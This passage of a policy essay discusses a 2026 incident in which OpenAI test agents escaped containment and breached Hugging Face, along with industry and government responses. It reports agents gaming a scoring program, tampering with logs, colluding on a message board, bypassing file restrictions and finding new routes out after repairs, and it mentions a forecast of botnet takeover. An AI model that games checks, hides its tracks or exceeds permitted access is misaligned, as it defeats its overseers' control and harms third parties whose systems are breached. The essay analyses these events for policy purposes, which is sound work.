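Still, legislators who were unwilling to act on hypothetical examples of AI escaping its developer's control now have a real one. Hugging Face's losses alone could justify a duty to contain such tests and report failures, and people worried about catastrophe would want the same duty. How much further the law should go would remain unsettled, since a catastrophic escape is still a forecast.

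### Whether better security would have been enough

Alarmed writers emphasise that nobody directed the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the six days they spent at OpenAI's offices trying to understand the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Greenblatt says in a summary of the findings that about 1,200 agents were involved, and that within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on every task in the test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program, and also tried to tamper with logs.

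Amodei expects this kind of behaviour to become much more dangerous. In September he worried that within six to twelve months, a similar group might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gives no calculation for this forecast in his opening argument, but readers will be able to check it by September 2027. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' more cautious claim that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

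A sceptic can explain the same events as bad management. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor listed monitoring, circuit breakers and "least privilege" among the ordinary ways to control AI, and OpenAI fell short on all three. It let many agents share a login, its staff did not stop the run after the June alert, and what some people knew about the message board did not reach those who needed it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also concludes that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

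The test's design contributed to the attack. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some may have had no solution. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. The agents would have had less reason to look for answers elsewhere if they could have earned credit for reporting that a task was impossible. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved fairly cautiously.

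Bad management does not explain all of the evidence. OpenAI repaired its systems on 5 and 6 July, but by 8 July the agents had found another way out. One of the earliest incidents, on 8 May, happened during an office task rather than a hacking test. An agent could not open files it needed to complete a spreadsheet, so it tried to get around the restriction. Employers will often give agents impossible office tasks by mistake, and they cannot redesign every task the way OpenAI could redesign a test.

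Some agents also identified the problem in their written reasoning. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and weighed this against its goal, while at least one other declined to take part. A model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why it acts, but it is hard to blame the attack entirely on agents lacking information about what was allowed. OpenAI also found that unauthorised communication and complex cheating had become more common during the model's training, which had rewarded some of the cheating.

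The incident therefore shows that agents can take harmful actions nobody asked for, and can work together to do so. It does not show that competent security would have failed, because OpenAI did not have it in place. It also does not show how often a released product would behave this way. OpenAI says the safeguards in its public products would have detected the activity, but that is its own assessment.

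Researchers could narrow the disagreement by rerunning the same models with better security and tasks the models can refuse. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to do this, and also to read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. In the July case, OpenAI decided which dates were in scope. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

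### The attack on Britain's work and pensions ministry

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and welfare benefits, detected a cyberattack on the night of 26 November. The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026) quotes the department's description of "an attempt to gain unauthorized access to our systems". The department took some services offline but kept paying benefits, and said it had no evidence that anyone had obtained personal details.

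On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) warns that this is not a completed forensic finding, and the government has not named the attackers or the tools. Nothing published so far suggests that an agent acted without instructions, as one did at Hugging Face. The attack looks more like misuse, in which people use AI to commit a familiar crime.

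The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency, says AI-assisted attacks have risen markedly since September. According to IBTimes UK, the agency found that these attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but exploited old weaknesses and gave attackers no abilities that ordinary criminals lacked. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience, because organisations already know how to fix many of those weaknesses. It also makes delaying those fixes riskier, because attackers who can test more systems are more likely to find the weaknesses that remain.

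Burnham had ordered an investigation and a review of defences across government within four days of the attack's detection. But the government still had to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which it had introduced in November 2025.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. He cited the Hugging Face attack and the growing use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which drives the plot of *AI 2027*. He wants companies to keep training models but improve them slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and he wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so.

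He thinks the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. Models at the time could not act as coherent agents, so he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This argument is reasonable for technical research, but it ignores the time that governments would also have gained to hire experts and write rules.

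His first step is for each frontier company to give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access that employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Unlike those supervisors, the evaluators would have no legal power, and a company could ask them to leave.

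In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and Amodei acknowledges that some of this coordination would need government support. The third step is to seek agreements with authoritarian governments, especially China's, while taking into account that compliance is hard to check.

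Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Neither man endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

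Amodei's essay also links to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of AI companies. The letter cannot commit those companies to anything, but they need their employees' skills, and employees can resign, as the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did in September.

In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Because laws take time, he wants companies to set standards while legislators work. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that embedded evaluators would make this easier, since each company could trust that the others were keeping the agreement.

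### What the pauses and the White House accord require

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI locked away the model that led it and delayed some of its largest training runs. On 28 September it halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. These decisions probably cost OpenAI money, but no outsider could have forced the company to make them, and none can stop it from reversing them.

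Anthropic went further on 30 November. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company postponed the start of training for its next frontier model from November by at least six weeks. It is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and says it has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help with AI research.

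Six weeks is a substantial delay for a company whose American rivals are often only a few months behind or ahead. But if the length of tasks that AI can handle doubles every four months, it grows by only about 27% in six weeks. The delay also gives legislators very little time, since even a quickly passed law like California's SB 53 took almost nine months.

The White House accord of 29 September covers more companies. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promises to monitor its models, partly so that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". It also promises to have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and assign a board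 committee to oversee the work.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that nobody can enforce it in court. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting without signing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord does not create a common auditor or specify how to test a model, so companies could comply whether they hired demanding or lenient auditors.

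| Response | What it binds anyone to do | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Nothing | There is no commitment to check |
| Amodei's first step | Nothing in law; Anthropic and OpenAI promised access for evaluators | Evaluators the company admits |
| OpenAI's pauses | Nothing once OpenAI decides to resume | Mainly OpenAI |
| Anthropic's delay | Nothing in law; Anthropic promised to wait until January | Anthropic and its evaluators |
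| White House accord | Nothing in law; six companies promised controls and audits | Auditors the companies choose |

Existing law can make some voluntary promises harder to break. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so if Anthropic wrote its 14-day wait into its framework, California's attorney general could penalise a breach. Anthropic could still amend the framework. It also became a listed company on 19 November, so shareholders can sue it for misleading them about important facts.

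In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety precautions by the time any model reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released a model under third-level precautions without having defined the fourth as fully as it had promised. Anthropic replied that it had changed its policy in October 2024 and that the earlier version was outdated. Companies do need to revise plans that no longer make sense, but other people can't rely much on a promise that a company can change on its own.

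Amodei now wants legislation to make such commitments compulsory. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. Mathur reports that regulators could block a commercial release, or even a company's internal training or use of a model, if they judged the risk unacceptable. This power would cover the secret models in *AI 2027*, and it goes well beyond what the companies signed at the White House.

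Amodei still considers a complete pause impossible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticises him from the alarmed side in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic hopes to start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic also encourages them to race towards superintelligence, and that even its own precautions are "woefully inadequate". Amodei concedes that Anthropic speeds up the whole field when it takes the lead.

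### Whether the companies have other motives

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes several suspicions about these warnings. One is that companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful, and another is that they want to distract the public from present harms. The most popular is that they want regulation that only a few large companies could satisfy. In January, Quartz had interpreted an earlier essay by Amodei as partly "a positioning statement".

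Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replies that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Several people also risked or gave up a lot of money to speak out. Kokotajlo left OpenAI at the risk of losing $2 million in shares, and Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares when he left Anthropic.

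Alexander also shows that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said publicly that he hoped competing laboratories could learn to cooperate on safety. Alexander adds that such a corporate plot would be very foolish.

This is strong evidence that the companies did not invent the danger to sell shares. It is weaker evidence for the laws they propose, because someone can sincerely fear a disaster and still prefer the remedy that suits their company. Wheeler's objection to licences applies here too. Anthropic can easily afford evaluators, audits and months of government testing, while a newcomer might run out of money before releasing anything.

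The timing also fits more than one explanation. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his September essay, and it raised $81 billion in November. But it announced its costly delay eleven days after the shares began trading, when bad news could upset its new investors. They might have taken the delay as a sign of how powerful the next model would be, or as lost revenue.

A more useful question is whom each proposal would restrain. Amodei's proposal would let a regulator stop Anthropic from training its own models, and Mowshowitz notes that Amodei opposes broad preemption of state laws, which many technology companies want. Neither position is an obvious way to make money. Amodei's proposals on China are more convenient for Anthropic. He wants to restrict exports of advanced chips and stop rivals from copying frontier models by training on their output without permission.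 Both measures could slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, but Anthropic would benefit from them even if it were wrong about the danger.
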